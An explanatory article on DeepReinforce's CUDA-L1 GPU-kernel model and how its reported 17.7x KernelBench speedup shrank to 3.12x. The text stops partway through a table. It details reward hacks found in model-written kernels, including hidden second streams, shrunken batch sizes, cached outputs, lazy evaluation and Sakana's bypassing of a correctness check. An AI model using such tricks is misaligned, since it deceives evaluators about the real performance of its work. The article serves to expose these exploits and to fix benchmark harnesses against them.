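# CUDA-L1: DeepReinforce's system for speeding up GPU code, and the dispute over its results

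## GPU kernels, KernelBench and the measurement of speed before July 2025

CUDA-L1 is a language model that rewrites programs for graphics processors (GPUs) so that they run faster. The company DeepReinforce (now called Ornith, according to LLM Reference) trained it by reinforcement learning. DeepReinforce published the work in July 2025 and claimed an average speedup of 17.7 times on KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark of 250 tasks. Outsiders then found faults in the timing and in the baseline code. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) now reports an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42. The dispute is mostly about how to measure the speed of a GPU program, and other projects had run into several of the same problems earlier that year.

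### How a GPU runs PyTorch code

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, usually to perform one operation such as a matrix multiplication. Programmers write kernels for NVIDIA GPUs in CUDA, the company's GPU programming platform and language. Most machine-learning researchers never need to write kernels because they use PyTorch, a Python library that supplies a ready-made kernel for each operation, often one that experts have tuned for years.

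By default, PyTorch runs a program one operation at a time, which is called eager mode. If the code multiplies two matrices, adds a bias and applies an activation function, the CPU launches three kernels in turn. Each kernel reads its input from the GPU's memory and writes its result back there.

Each launch also takes a few microseconds, whatever the size of the job. In a hypothetical task, three operations run as separate kernels, and each launch takes 5 microseconds and does not overlap with the arithmetic. If the tensors (the arrays of numbers that the kernels work on) are small and each operation needs 2 microseconds of arithmetic, the task takes 21 microseconds, of which 15 are launches. Fusing the three operations into one kernel cuts the total to 11 microseconds, a 1.9x speedup, without making the arithmetic any faster. If the tensors are large enough that each operation needs 2,000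 microseconds, removing the same two launches barely changes the total time.

Two standard tools reduce this overhead without anyone writing a kernel. PyTorch's built-in compiler, torch.compile, merges and tunes operations automatically. A CUDA Graph records a sequence of GPU operations so that the CPU can replay them with one launch. NVIDIA's *Constant Time Launch for Straight-Line CUDA Graphs and Other Performance Enhancements* reports that the CPU takes about 2.5 microseconds plus one nanosecond per kernel to relaunch a simple graph, so launching a chain of 100 kernels takes about 2.6 microseconds. torch.compile can also use CUDA Graphs through its "reduce-overhead" mode.

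Neither tool always helps. Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *PyGraph*, found that CUDA Graphs slow programs down in many cases, partly because of extra data copying. Still, a speedup is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline, because when a model's code beats eager PyTorch on a small task, a user may have been able to get the same gain from a single call to torch.compile.

### Streams and timing events

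The CPU puts operations in a queue for the GPU and moves on without waiting, so a timer on the CPU can stop before the GPU has finished. PyTorch's documentation warns that timings without synchronisation are inaccurate and recommends using events to measure time. An event is a marker in the queue, and the GPU records the time when it reaches it. The program places one event before the work and one after it, waits for the GPU to finish, and takes the difference between the two times.

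CUDA calls such a queue a stream. Work goes into a default stream unless the code names another, and one application can use several streams at once, as NVIDIA's *Asynchronous Execution* explains. This is a legitimate way to keep a GPU busy, but it complicates timing because an event marks progress only in its own stream. If a program moves its matrix multiplication to a second stream without making the first stream wait for it, the GPU can reach the closing event in the first stream while the multiplication is still running. The measured time is then too short.

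### KernelBench

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, set out to test whether language models can write fast and correct kernels. Their 250 tasks fall into three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplications, convolutions and loss functions.
- Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, such as a convolution followed by a bias and an activation function, which a good programmer would fuse.
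- Level 3 has 50 whole neural networks, among them AlexNet and a small GPT.

Each KernelBench task consists of PyTorch reference code and a function that generates random inputs of a fixed shape. The model must return new code with the same output. It may replace every operation with its own kernel or leave some in PyTorch.

The correctness test runs both programs on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs. *KernelBench*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's launch post for the benchmark, gives the tolerance as 0.01, both absolute and relative, and calls it generous. Ouyang and colleagues defended the small number of inputs with a check on 100 generated kernels. The 50 kernels that passed all five tests also passed 100 tests, and the 19 that returned wrong values failed every time. Five inputs are therefore enough to catch ordinary mistakes, but their check is weaker evidence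 about code from a model that was rewarded in training for passing this test.

For the timing, the harness (the program that runs the tests) executes each version three times to warm up and then 100 times between two CUDA events. It takes the mean of the 100 runs and computes

speedup = T(reference) / T(new code),

so that 2 means half the running time. Ouyang and colleagues did not average these speedups across tasks. Their main measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the new code is correct and has a speedup above a threshold p:

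fast_p = (1/N) × (number of tasks with correct code and speedup > p).

By this measure the models of early 2025 did badly. The best of them, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, beat eager PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the tasks in a single attempt. The results also depended on the baseline. On Level 1, DeepSeek-R1 unexpectedly beat torch.compile on more tasks (38%) than eager PyTorch (12%), because torch.compile adds overhead each time the code runs, which is significant for a small kernel. torch.compile is generally harder to beat on Levels 2 and 3, where it can fuse operations.

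When the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later revised the benchmark in *KernelBench v0.1*, it credited the researcher Tri Dao with pointing out that dozens of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks were small enough to run in microseconds on an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. The lab enlarged the task for the activation function ReLU, raising its running time from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, so that launch overhead would no longer hide the differences between good and bad kernels. All the work from the first half of 2025 predates this revision.

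Some reference programs were also wasteful. One Level 1 task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, by another matrix. The reference code builds the full diagonal matrix and performs an ordinary matrix multiplication, but scaling each row of the other matrix by one number gives the same result. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, a model that used this shortcut got correct output and a 13-fold speedup. The gain was real, but its size owed more to the naive reference than to skill in GPU programming.

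### Why the mean and the median differ

A single result of that kind can dominate an average. If a model rewrites five programs and achieves speedups of 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, the mean speedup is 1.2. If the fifth speedup were 50 instead, the mean would be 10.9.

| Summary of the five tasks | Fifth speedup is 1.5 | Fifth speedup is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 10.90 |
| Median | 1.20 | 1.20 |
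| Geometric mean | 1.19 | 2.39 |
| Speedup of all five together, if each reference takes 1 ms | 1.17 | 1.38 |

The mean rises ninefold, while the median, the middle value, stays the same. The geometric mean (the fifth root of the five speedups multiplied together) lies between them. The last row is closest to what a user would notice. However large the speedup on one task, it can save at most the millisecond that task takes, so the five programs together finish only 1.38 times as fast. "An average of 10.9 times" can therefore be correct and honestly reported even though a typical program does not run eleven times as fast.

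Cheating makes this worse, because timing faults tend to produce very large speedups, which the mean is most sensitive to.

### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Kernel writing seems well suited to this method because a computer can check the output and time the code without human involvement. But training favours whatever scores well, even if it isn't what the designer wanted. *EvilGenie* (2025) defines reward hacking as optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. For kernels, the reward depends on the measured run time and a comparison of outputs, and a model can sometimes score higher by exploiting a flaw in either than by making the code faster.

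The same thing happens without any training when a search generates many candidates and keeps the fastest, as it did in the best-known case before CUDA-L1.

### Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI published a system that prompted existing language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA, then improved the results by evolutionary search. It timed batches of kernels and put the good ones into the next prompts. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system's code was at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 on those 186 and 1.34 over all 250. They reported speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations, including diagonal matrix multiplication. Sakana's publicity led with the largest speedups, and Import AI (2025) quotes its claim of speedups "as high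 as 10—100x".

The claim lasted a few days. Users on X reran the code, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a bug in the code and added that wildly different results from two benchmark runs should have made Sakana stop and think. Sakana then admitted that its search had exploited a memory flaw in the test program, which let some kernels bypass the correctness check.

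Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said the true gain was nearer 10% to 100%, based on preliminary results, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That is a speedup of 1.1 to 2, and the medians Lange and colleagues had reported were already within that range. The company has since replaced the original page with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which presents a stricter benchmark and criticises existing ones for "exploitable loopholes".

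### METR's exclusions

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its own study, *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, in the same month and was more careful about what it counted. A program called KernelAgent gave each model up to 300 attempts per task and kept the fastest correct one. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an average speedup of 1.81, and taking the best solution from any model on each task gave an average of 2.01. Both averages are geometric means, which reduce the effect of outliers. METR substituted the reference code wherever every attempt was slower, so no task could score below 1.

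Before computing those figures, METR removed 17 solutions that used CUDA streams, without alleging any cheating. Its harness could not measure work across several streams unless the solution synchronised them, so METR could not tell a fast program from one whose work was not timed. METR did this five months before DeepReinforce published CUDA-L1.

METR threw out one more implausibly fast result after reading the code. The solution had asked PyTorch for a block of memory without filling it, and METR believes PyTorch returned the block where the reference program had just left the right answer, which would let code pass the test without computing anything. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab later showed how to calculate when a result is too fast to be possible. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 performs at most about 990 trillion per second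 in the example's 16-bit format, so any measured time under 0.138 milliseconds is physically impossible.

METR also dropped 45 of the 250 tasks as unsound. Some had outputs so close to zero that a wrong answer could fall within the tolerance. Others had the same output for every input. For example, the numbers returned by the softmax function sum to one, so their mean is always the same, and a program can return that constant without computing the softmax. METR cautioned that even the remaining tasks were much easier than the work of professional kernel engineers, because the reference programs were naive PyTorch and not highly optimised CUDA.

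### Kevin and its repairs to the harness

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) came closest to what DeepReinforce was attempting. The team, at Stanford and the company Cognition AI, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion parameters on 180 KernelBench tasks, and published in July 2025, the same month as CUDA-L1. Before training, they enlarged the tensors in tasks where launch overhead took up much of the running time, and they fixed a bug of the kind METR had met. The harness ran the reference program immediately before the new kernel, whose output could be placed in memory that still held the reference's answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the output could pass. They fixed this by running the new kernel first.

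Reward hacking still occurred. In early experiments, a smaller model often copied the PyTorch reference outright, which earned credit for a correct answer at a speedup of 1.0, or wrapped a broken kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch. The larger model used a subtler method on Level 2, writing kernels for the trivial operations and leaving the computationally heavy convolution to PyTorch. The researchers responded with rules that gave such code a reward of zero.

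Kevin reached a mean speedup of 1.10 over eager PyTorch on 100 tasks held out of training, compared with 0.53 for the same model before training. This result uses the best of 16 attempts per task, each with eight rounds of revision. Tasks with no correct kernel counted as zero, which lowered the mean. The rules against PyTorch operators also prevented the model from keeping the library's kernels where they were already good.

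## How CUDA-L1 was trained

DeepReinforce started from DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model with 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as Kevin has. Li and colleagues gave it five attempts at each KernelBench task and kept the best one. It produced working code for 99 of the 250 tasks, and on nine of them the code ran more than 1% faster than the reference code. They attribute these poor results to the scarcity of CUDA code in such models' training data.

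A model this weak learns little from a reward for speed, because most of its programs do not work and earn nothing. DeepReinforce therefore trained the model in three stages. The first two taught it to write working code, and only the third rewarded speed.

### Stages 1 and 2: code that works

In stage 1, Li and colleagues asked six models (GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1-405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to write a faster version of each KernelBench reference program. Each model had up to 20 attempts per task and stopped after two successes. The researchers collected 2,105 programs out of a possible 3,000. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to predict these programs token by token (a token is a word or part of one) when given the reference code and the same request.

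A program counted as a success if it compiled, finished within 1,000 times the reference code's running time, and gave matching output on 1,000 random inputs. Li and colleagues found KernelBench's five inputs too few. Although the request was for faster code, the filter did not require it, so a program 900 times slower than the reference could enter the training set.

In stage 2, the model wrote a batch of programs. DeepReinforce discarded those that failed an automatic test and trained the model on the rest. The updated model then wrote the next batch. Speed was again not a selection criterion.

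Stage 2 is a simple case of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for a working program and 0 for any other. Many versions of REINFORCE also subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. If 30% of the programs work, subtracting 0.3 gives each working program a weight of 0.7 and each failure −0.3, so training also pushes the model away from its failures. Li and colleagues found training more stable without a baseline. They suspect that the many failures at this stage would have produced too many negative updates.

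### Stage 3: putting the scores in the prompt

The next step could be to reward each program by its speedup and have an ordinary algorithm such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) adjust the model's weights. The model would then learn from the scores only through gradual changes to its weights. Its prompt would contain the task but no information about which earlier attempts were fast, so it could not work out why one of them beat another.

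Contrastive RL, DeepReinforce's method, puts earlier scores into the prompt. Each prompt has four parts:

- a description of the task, with the reference code
- exemplars, which are earlier programs with their measured speedups
- instructions for the format of the answer
- rules against some kinds of cheating, such as reusing old results or changing the size of the task

Li and colleagues say they used two exemplars, although the sample prompt in their paper has places for four. Unlike the Kevin team's rules, the rules in that prompt do not forbid PyTorch operators, so CUDA-L1 could keep PyTorch's own kernels wherever they were hard to beat.

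The model must first compare the exemplars and explain why some are faster, then describe its plan in numbered points, and finally write the code. In the launch post, Li and colleagues give an example with three kernels that have speedups of 1.2, 2.8 and 1.5. The model has to explain what the second kernel does that the others do not, then write one that is faster than all three.

The reward depends only on the finished code, so a fast program gets the same reward whether the analysis the model wrote before it is right or wrong. The analysis is therefore weak evidence that the model understands why its code is fast.

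DeepReinforce uses each score to update the model's weights through GRPO, and also stores it with the program in a database, so that the program can serve as an exemplar in a later prompt. Plain GRPO only updates the weights, while evolutionary search, the method behind Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, keeps the weights frozen and only reuses scored programs as exemplars. Li and colleagues expect the two uses to reinforce each other, since a better model writes better exemplars, which lead to better programs to train on.

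Li and colleagues write that contrastive RL "drives convergence toward optimal performance" and compare it to the EM algorithm, a statistical method that alternates between two kinds of estimate. There is a proof that no step of the EM algorithm makes the fit worse. Li and colleagues offer no such proof for contrastive RL, so the evidence for it comes from their experiments.

### How GRPO uses the scores

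For each prompt the model writes a group of programs. GRPO converts the reward r_i of each program into a relative score:

relative score of program i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose a group of four programs has speedups of 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.8. The mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the relative scores are −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. The second program is faster than the reference code, but its score is negative because its speedup is below the group's mean.

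Multiplying all four speedups by ten would not change the relative scores, so a task with an easy 50-fold shortcut does not automatically outweigh the other tasks in training. DeepReinforce also clips unusually large rewards as one of several defences against reward hacking.

The training then adjusts the weights to increase an objective, which GRPO builds up as follows:

1. For every token in an answer, it divides the token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the version that wrote the answer.
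2. It multiplies this ratio by the answer's relative score. The objective therefore increases when tokens from above-average answers become more likely and tokens from below-average answers become less likely.
3. It limits the credit for any one token. If the limit is 20%, for example, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than a fifth brings no further gain.
4. It averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the group, so a long answer has no more weight than a short one.
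5. It subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's predictions move away from those of a fixed reference model.

The limit and the penalty keep a few lucky results from changing the model too much at once. None of these steps is specific to contrastive RL, which changes the prompt but not the update rule.

### How DeepReinforce chose the exemplars

Li and colleagues wanted exemplars that were fast, so that the model had good code to build on, and that differed in speed, so that there was something to compare. They sorted the stored programs into buckets by speedup, drew two different buckets, and picked one program at random from each. The probability of drawing bucket i is

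P(i) = exp((s_i − μ) / τ) / Σ_j exp((s_j − μ) / τ),

where s_i is the average speedup in the bucket, μ is the mean of all the bucket averages, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the buckets. The temperature τ controls how strongly the draw favours fast buckets. Li and colleagues do not report the value they used.

With three buckets that average 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0, the probabilities for the first draw are:

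| Average speedup in the bucket | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 29% |
| 3.0 | 74% | 47% |

At temperature 1, the fastest bucket is drawn first about three times in four. If the second draw uses the same formula on the two remaining buckets, 96% of prompts will contain a program from the fastest bucket. The other exemplar has to come from a different bucket, so nearly every prompt pairs a fast program with a slower one.

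Li and colleagues present the subtraction of μ as their improvement on the usual formula. They write that it stabilises the distribution and stops the absolute size of the scores from dominating the selection. It cannot do either, because it cancels out:

exp((s_i − μ) / τ) = exp(s_i / τ) × exp(−μ / τ).

The last factor is the same for every bucket, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator. In the example, μ is 1.83, and subtracting it shrinks the three terms from 2.72, 4.48 and 20.09 to 0.43, 0.72 and 3.21. The probabilities remain 10%, 16% and 74%.

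The size of the scores still matters a lot. If the three buckets averaged 2, 3 and 6 instead, the fastest would be picked first 94% of the time, with or without the subtraction. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation would have removed this effect. The formula still favours fast programs, so the mistake does not invalidate the results, but the method amounts to ordinary temperature sampling over buckets.

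### Timing the programs

The reward for a working program is its speedup, which DeepReinforce measured on A100s, the generation of NVIDIA data-centre GPUs before the H100. Li and colleagues found that the measured time of one and the same program varied considerably from run to run, and this made training unstable. They took these precautions:

- Each measurement had a GPU to itself. Sharing a GPU made timings much less consistent, even when the GPU seemed to have capacity to spare.
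- Every round ran both the reference code and the new code, in random order, because the program that runs second benefits from a GPU that is already warmed up.
- The rounds went on for 30 minutes per program, which gave between tens of thousands and a million measurements.
- They divided the measurements into seven buckets and averaged each one. If the variance between the seven averages was above 0.005, they threw the result away. Otherwise the median of the seven became the reward.
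- They cut the result to two decimal places in the direction of 1, so 1.118 became 1.11 and 0.992 became 1.00.
- If a speedup was above 3, or more than twice the previous best, they repeated the measurement on a second A100 and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10%.

This is far more careful than KernelBench's 100 runs in a row, but it takes a lot of GPU time. If the model wrote eight programs for each of the 250 tasks, timing them once would take 1,000 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues report neither the actual group size nor the total computing power they used, so readers can't tell from the paper what repeating the training would cost.

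All these precautions remove noise, meaning errors that vary from one measurement to the next, but not an error that is the same every time. If a program moves its work to a second stream where the timer misses it, all the measurements are too short by a similar amount. The seven averages therefore agree with one another, and repeating the test on the second GPU reproduces the false result.

### What each part contributed

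Li and colleagues also ran ablations, training versions of the model with parts of the method missing or changed. The results below come from the corrected paper. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted it as a poster for 2026, according to the paper's conference page. Speeds are relative to the default baseline, the KernelBench reference code in ordinary PyTorch, on the same 250 tasks that DeepReinforce used for training. A task without working code counts as zero.

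| Version | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Tasks with working code | Tasks sped up by more than 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 only | 1.14 | 1.00 | 240 | 50 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 247 | 175 |
| Stages 1 and 2, then plain GRPO | 2.41 | 1.33 | 247 | 207 |
| Stages 1 and 2, then contrastive RL with random exemplars | 2.14 | 1.21 | 241 | 186 |
| Stages 1 and 2, then contrastive RL with bucket sampling | 3.12 | 1.42 | 249 | 226 |
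| Stages 1 and 2, then contrastive RL with island sampling | 3.21 | 1.40 | 249 | 223 |
| Frozen DeepSeek-V3 with evolutionary prompting | 1.32 | 1.03 | 247 | 113 |
| Frozen DeepSeek-R1 with evolutionary prompting | 1.41 | 1.17 | 248 | 162 |

Stage 2 did not reward speed, but it raised the number of tasks on which the model beat the reference code from 50 to 175. Most of the speedups were small, and the median rose only to 1.09.

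Plain GRPO did much better than the paper's argument for contrastive RL suggests. Li and colleagues write that standard algorithms such as GRPO "perform poorly" on this task, but in their own table, plain GRPO raised the mean speedup from 1.36 to 2.41 and the median from 1.09 to 1.33. Contrastive RL with bucket sampling reached 3.12 and 1.42. Plain GRPO therefore achieved nearly three-quarters of stage 3's improvement in the median.

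Random exemplars did worse than no exemplars. They lowered the mean from 2.41 to 2.14 and the median from 1.33 to 1.21, and the model produced working code on six fewer tasks. Showing the model earlier programs with their scores is therefore not enough to help it. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt has to include competitive programs.

The model may benefit from comparing a fast program with a slow one, as the name "contrastive" implies. A simpler possibility is that it just benefits from having a fast program to copy and improve. Testing a version with the same exemplars but no scores, or one with only the fastest program, would help separate these explanations, but the ablation includes neither.

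Island sampling, which Li and colleagues borrowed from evolutionary search, keeps the stored programs in separate populations and builds each prompt from a single population. It periodically empties the worse half of the populations and refills them with programs from the better half. Its mean speedup was slightly higher than that of bucket sampling, and its median slightly lower. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods and chose bucket sampling because it is simpler.

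Evolutionary prompting, with no further training, raised DeepSeek-R1's mean speedup from 0.88 to 1.41, partly because the number of tasks with working code rose from 179 to 248. That is slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 after two stages of training, but well below any version trained with reinforcement learning. CUDA-L1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, so that model is the closer comparison, and its median speedup with evolutionary prompting was only 1.03.

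These comparisons support the claim that changing the weights helps, but they do not show by how much, because Li and colleagues do not state how many programs each method could generate and test. A search that tries more programs will usually find faster ones, even if the model has learned nothing.

Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. Reinforcement learning results can vary noticeably with the random seed, so some of the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. The means are also sensitive to single tasks. The largest speedup was 120 with bucket sampling and 84.6 with plain GRPO, and this difference alone accounts for 0.14 of the 0.71 gap between their means. The ranking of random exemplars, plain GRPO and bucket sampling is the same by mean, median and number of tasks sped up, which makes it more credible than the mean alone would.

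The paper's text also disagrees with its table about how often each version beat the reference code:

| Version | Share of tasks sped up, from the counts in the table | Share given in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 only | 20.0% | 22.4% |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 70.0% | 66% |
| Plain GRPO | 82.8% | 88.4% |
| Contrastive RL, random exemplars | 74.4% | 82.4% |
| Contrastive RL, bucket sampling | 90.4% | 96% |
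| Contrastive RL, island sampling | 89.2% | 95.2% |
| Frozen DeepSeek-R1, evolutionary prompting | 64.8% | 72.4% |

Li and colleagues also claim in the text that every frozen model with evolutionary prompting sped up more than 70% of the tasks. By the table's counts, none did, and Llama 3.1-405B sped up 35%. Bucket sampling ranks first in both the text and the table, but the order below it differs. In the table, the model sped up more tasks after stages 1 and 2 than frozen DeepSeek-R1 did with evolutionary prompting, but the text's percentages reverse that order. The table is more reliable, since its 226 tasks for bucket sampling match the 90.4% in Li and colleagues' main results.

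## The first claim of 17.7 times and the faults found in it, July and August 2025

The first version of DeepReinforce's paper, dated 18 July 2025, gave much higher speedups than the corrected one. On the A100, Li and colleagues reported a mean speedup of 17.7 times, a median of 1.81 and a maximum of 449. The typical program ran less than twice as fast as the reference code, but a minority of very large speedups raised the mean.

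Many of the large speedups were in Level 3, KernelBench's 50 whole neural networks. The mean speedup in Level 3 was 50.8 times, so a fifth of the tasks contributed about 57% of the sum of all the speedups. The other 200 tasks averaged about 9.4 times. It is odd that the largest gains were in Level 3, because whole networks typically spend much of their time on convolutions and matrix multiplications, for which PyTorch already has heavily tuned kernels.

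Li and colleagues also ran the programs on five other types of GPU and got mean speedups between 13.9 and 19.0 times. They took this as evidence of "excellent portability". The largest speedup on the H100 was 1,001 times, and the task that produced it accounted for 4.0 of the H100's mean of 17.8.

### An outside test of five tasks

A user who had tested some of the programs together with others posted a long criticism on the paper's Hugging Face page, where readers can comment on new research. The group had found "severe benchmarking errors and poor baselines" in every task it examined. Three of the complaints concerned the measurements:

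- The harness did not synchronise properly when a program used streams other than the default one.
- It did not clear the GPU's caches between repeated runs. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, so a program that runs again on the same input can find some of its data there and finish sooner than it would in normal use.
- Some programs passed the correctness test with results cached during the warm-up runs, but returned wrong results afterwards.

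A test that checks only a program's first call can miss errors in later calls if they take a different path. DeepReinforce's published program for an LSTM, an older type of neural network, runs the network normally on its first call and records a CUDA Graph, which later calls replay. This is a legitimate technique, but such a test would miss an error in the replay.

The other complaints were mostly about fairness. Some programs were fast because they used CUDA Graphs or PyTorch settings that anyone could also have turned on for the reference code, and some contained no new CUDA code.

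The user had tested five randomly chosen tasks. After fixing the timing and removing CUDA Graphs, special settings and other features of the framework, the user found speedups below 1.5 times on all five.

Five tasks are a small sample, but the result is informative. Even in the corrected results, only slightly more than half of the tasks have speedups below 1.5, so five random tasks would all fall below 1.5 about 4% or 5% of the time. However, the user's test was stricter than DeepReinforce's because it also removed the framework features, so it cannot show how much of the lost speedup was a timing error and how much was a real gain that a PyTorch user could have had without CUDA-L1.

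Li and colleagues thanked the user and replied that they had fixed the time synchronisation, added comparisons with torch.compile and CUDA Graphs, and released their CUDA Graph versions of the KernelBench tasks. They listed no fixes for the caches, the PyTorch settings or the programs that went wrong after warm-up.

### How programs hid their work from the timer

The synchronisation fault did the most damage. KernelBench's harness placed both of its timing events in the main stream, so it measured only how long that stream took. Suppose that the reference code for a task takes 4 milliseconds, and that a new program does exactly the same work at the same speed, but in a second stream:

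1. The harness places the opening event in the main stream, and the GPU records the time.
2. The program creates a second stream and puts the computation there, without making the main stream wait for it.
3. The main stream has almost nothing to do, so the GPU reaches the closing event after, say, 0.2 milliseconds.
4. The harness waits for the whole GPU to finish, which takes another 3.8 milliseconds. The GPU has already recorded the closing time, so this wait does not count.
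5. The output is now complete and correct. The harness divides 4 by 0.2 and reports a speedup of 20.

The harness did wait for all the streams to finish, but only after recording the closing event, which makes the fault easy to overlook when reading the code. The correctness test did not catch it because the computation had finished by the time the test checked the output.

Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) exploited this fault, which led to an overall speedup of about 18 times that they call "entirely artificial". This matches the 17.7 times in the first version, so the fault was evidently present in the published results and not only in early experiments.

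Rechecking large speedups on a second A100 could not catch the timing fault, because that GPU ran the same faulty timing code. If the second card is 5% slower, the reference code takes 4.2 milliseconds and the main stream takes 0.21, so the measured speedup is again 20. The same applies to the five other types of GPU. Similar average speedups across all of them were weak evidence that the kernels were portable, because the timing fault could also produce similar averages.

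The fix makes the main stream wait for the program's other streams before the GPU reaches the closing event. In the example, the measured time rises to 4 milliseconds and the speedup falls to 1. Programs that use several streams to do real work in parallel keep their speedup, so DeepReinforce did not have to exclude them, which METR had done in February. Li and colleagues add that changing the prompt was not enough to solve the problem.

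Their published fix goes through a list of the program's streams and works only if that list is complete. A harness could avoid needing the list by waiting for the whole GPU to finish before it records the closing event. This would add a little processor overhead to each measurement, which would matter mainly for very short tasks.

DeepReinforce had inherited the fault from KernelBench, and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab now lists computing on one stream while timing another among the known hacks. Later evidence suggests that fairly few individual attempts use this hack. SOL-ExecBench, a kernel benchmark published in March 2026, rejected 14.5% of AI agents' submissions for using exploits. Hidden streams accounted for 2.5% of all submissions, compared with 32.8% of CUDA-L1's programs.

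The two rates are less far apart than they look, because DeepReinforce's figure describes the programs that remained after a search for the highest score. Suppose that 2.5% of attempts hide their work in another stream and that a search keeps the fastest of 20 attempts at each task. If the attempts are independent and a hidden stream always wins, the search will end with a hacked program on

1 − 0.975^20 = 40%

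of the tasks. Reinforcement learning can raise the share further, since each success makes the same trick more likely in later attempts.

### Smaller tasks, cached results and lazy evaluation

The first version of the paper named only two hacks, and neither involved streams. In one, the model learned to write code that lowered the parameters of a KernelBench task, such as the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) and the dimensions of the tensors. A program that cuts the batch size from 128 to 16 does an eighth of the work, so it can look much faster even if the kernel is no better.

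The other was to reuse old results. The program stored each output under the memory address of the input that produced it. If a later input had the same address, the program returned the stored output without computing anything. PyTorch reuses memory, so a new input can easily occupy an old address. The stored output should then fail the correctness test, because it was computed from different numbers. Li and colleagues explain that a few programs passed anyway because the test accepts small differences. A stored output is most likely to pass on tasks whose output barely depends on the input, like those that METR had dropped.

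DeepReinforce's prompt forbids both hacks, but a model in training can still break a rule if doing so earns a reward, so the test harness also needs to check for them. To catch shrunken tasks, it can take the parameters from the original task and reject outputs of the wrong size. To catch cached results, it can put new numbers at the same memory address before each test and require the output to change accordingly.

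GitHub users found a further hack, lazy evaluation. The program returns a placeholder that does not yet contain the result, and the timer stops. The computation starts only when the correctness test reads the values, so the values it checks are correct. Waiting for every stream does not help, because no stream contains the work when the timer stops. The remedy is to accept only an ordinary PyTorch tensor whose values are already in the GPU's memory by then.

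Hidden streams and lazy evaluation both produce correct outputs, so DeepReinforce's 1,000 random test inputs could not expose them.

### The checking model and the database of hacks

DeepReinforce also tried to detect cheating during training. When a reward jumped, it gave the program to a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, and asked whether the code exploited the scoring. Li and colleagues report that this check caught hacks more than 60% of the time.

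That is useful for filtering but unlikely to stop every hack, because a model in training makes many attempts. If the check has an independent 60% chance of catching each hacked program, it has a 0.6% chance of catching ten in a row. A missed hack also does unusual harm in contrastive RL. Its very high score makes it likely to become an exemplar, and the model must then explain why it is fast and try to improve on it.

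DeepReinforce kept a database of known hacks and put the three most similar cases in the checking model's prompt. It found similar cases by comparing the structure of the code and its performance profile. In their launch post, Li and colleagues write that the database held more than 500 patterns and that this context improved detection accuracy by 25%. They also describe further checks for suspicious results, such as a speedup above 10 times on a simple operation, including checks of memory use and how busy the GPU was.

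A database of past hacks helps most against variations on them and much less against new kinds of hack. The paper's list in July did not include hidden streams, and whatever checks DeepReinforce ran before publication missed this hack in a third of the programs.

### Why clipping the rewards did little

The last defence was to limit the size of the reward. Li and colleagues first normalise each reward r and then clip it:

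normalised reward = (r − μ) / σ

smoothed reward = the normalised reward, limited to the range from −k to k.

Here μ is the mean of the rewards, σ is their standard deviation and k is 1.5. GRPO then normalises the smoothed rewards again within each group of programs.

How much clipping helps depends on which rewards are used to calculate μ and σ. The paper refers only to "the reward distribution". Suppose it means the current group's rewards, and that four programs score 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 18, the last through a hack. The mean is 5.43 and the standard deviation 7.26, so the normalised rewards are −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73. Clipping lowers only the last, to 1.50, and it returns to 1.73 when GRPO normalises the group again.

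The launch post describes a better arrangement. There, μ and σ are rolling statistics, which DeepReinforce updated every 100 iterations, so one hack has little influence on them. If the rolling mean is 1.3 and the rolling standard deviation 0.4, the hacked program's normalised reward is 41.75, and clipping reduces it to 1.50. The table compares the two readings:

| Measured speedup | Group statistics, after clipping | Group statistics, after GRPO | Rolling statistics, after clipping | Rolling statistics, after GRPO |
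|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.97 |
| 1.2 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.25 | −0.65 |
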